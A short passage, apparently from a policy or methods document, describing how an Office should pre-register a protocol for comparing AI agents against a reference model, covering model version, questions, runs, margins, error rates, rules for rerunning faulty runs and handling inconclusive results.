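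All this depends on a protocol that the Office fixes before it sees any results. The protocol should specify the version of the reference model, the questions, the agent software, the number of runs, the margin, the error rate and when the Office will analyse the data. It should also define which technical faults justify repeating a run, and the Office should apply that definition whichever side the faulty run favoured. Finally, the protocol should state what happens if the last analysis is still inconclusive, because otherwise the losing side will ask for another batch of questions.
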